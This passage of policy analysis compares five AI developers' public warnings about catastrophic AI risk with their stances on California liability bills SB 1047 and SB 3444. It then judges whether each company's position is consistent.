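| OpenAI | September 2026: Altman said there "might be significant risk" if AI companies and the world didn't change how they worked | August 2024: opposed SB 1047, without discussing misuse. 2026: backed SB 3444, then wrote that developers should not get "blanket safe harbors" |
| Anthropic | October 2026: warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" | July 2024: asked for developers to share liability for some catastrophes. April 2026: opposed SB 3444. November 2026: left liability out of its chief executive's principles for legislation |
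| Google | July 2026: Hassabis proposed outside testing, citing dangerous cyber and bioweapon capabilities | 2024: opposed SB 1047 and wanted rules aimed at people who exploit AI. No known statement on the 2026 liability bills |
| Meta | February 2025: published a policy on models that could enable catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attacks | June 2024: objected to liability for scenarios that developers can't prevent. No known statement on the 2026 liability bills |
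| xAI | September 2026: Musk called for the industry to slow its most advanced work | August 2024: Musk said California should probably pass SB 1047. July 2026: sued a user over illegal images made with Grok |

The charge of inconsistency fits OpenAI best. None of the four reasons given earlier accounts for its support of SB 3444. Blaming the misuser can't justify protecting developers from liability when models act on their own, and a company that preferred strict rules would not have backed a bill with such weak ones. But Altman's warning was conditional. He told Fortune that it would be "insane" not to change how companies and governments handle the technology, and someone who expects those changes may think the remaining risk is small. OpenAI could remove much of the doubt by saying which legal claims victims should still be able to bring after a catastrophe.

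Anthropic is the only one of the five developers known to have asked for shared liability, so the charge of inconsistency is mostly unfair to it. Its recent silence on the subject is harder to explain. It asked in 2024, when Amodei thought the dangers were still taking shape. He now says they have arrived, yet his 2026 proposals leave out shared liability.

Google's position is coherent if it prefers testing before release to lawsuits afterward. Hassabis's proposal supports that reading, although the reviews he proposes would be voluntary at first. Google has said too little about liability since 2024 to show whether it would also accept a negligence rule.

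Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist when the company opposed SB 1047, has dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. Someone who doesn't believe in the danger can consistently reject liability for it, although he may be wrong about the danger. Meta's own policy was more cautious. In 2025 the company promised not to release a model that would significantly help someone carry out a catastrophic attack. If Meta means to keep that promise, a negligence rule for catastrophes should require little more of it, since it would already be taking the main precaution that a court might demand. It could still fear that a jury would get the facts wrong.

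Musk, whose views are the most visible at xAI, has warned about AI for years and was willing to accept SB 1047, including its duties to guard against misuse by other people. Suing a user is consistent with that. xAI's conduct in the suits over Grok's images will be a better test. So far it has mostly tried to delay those cases or move them to Texas, which any defendant might do regardless of its beliefs about catastrophes.
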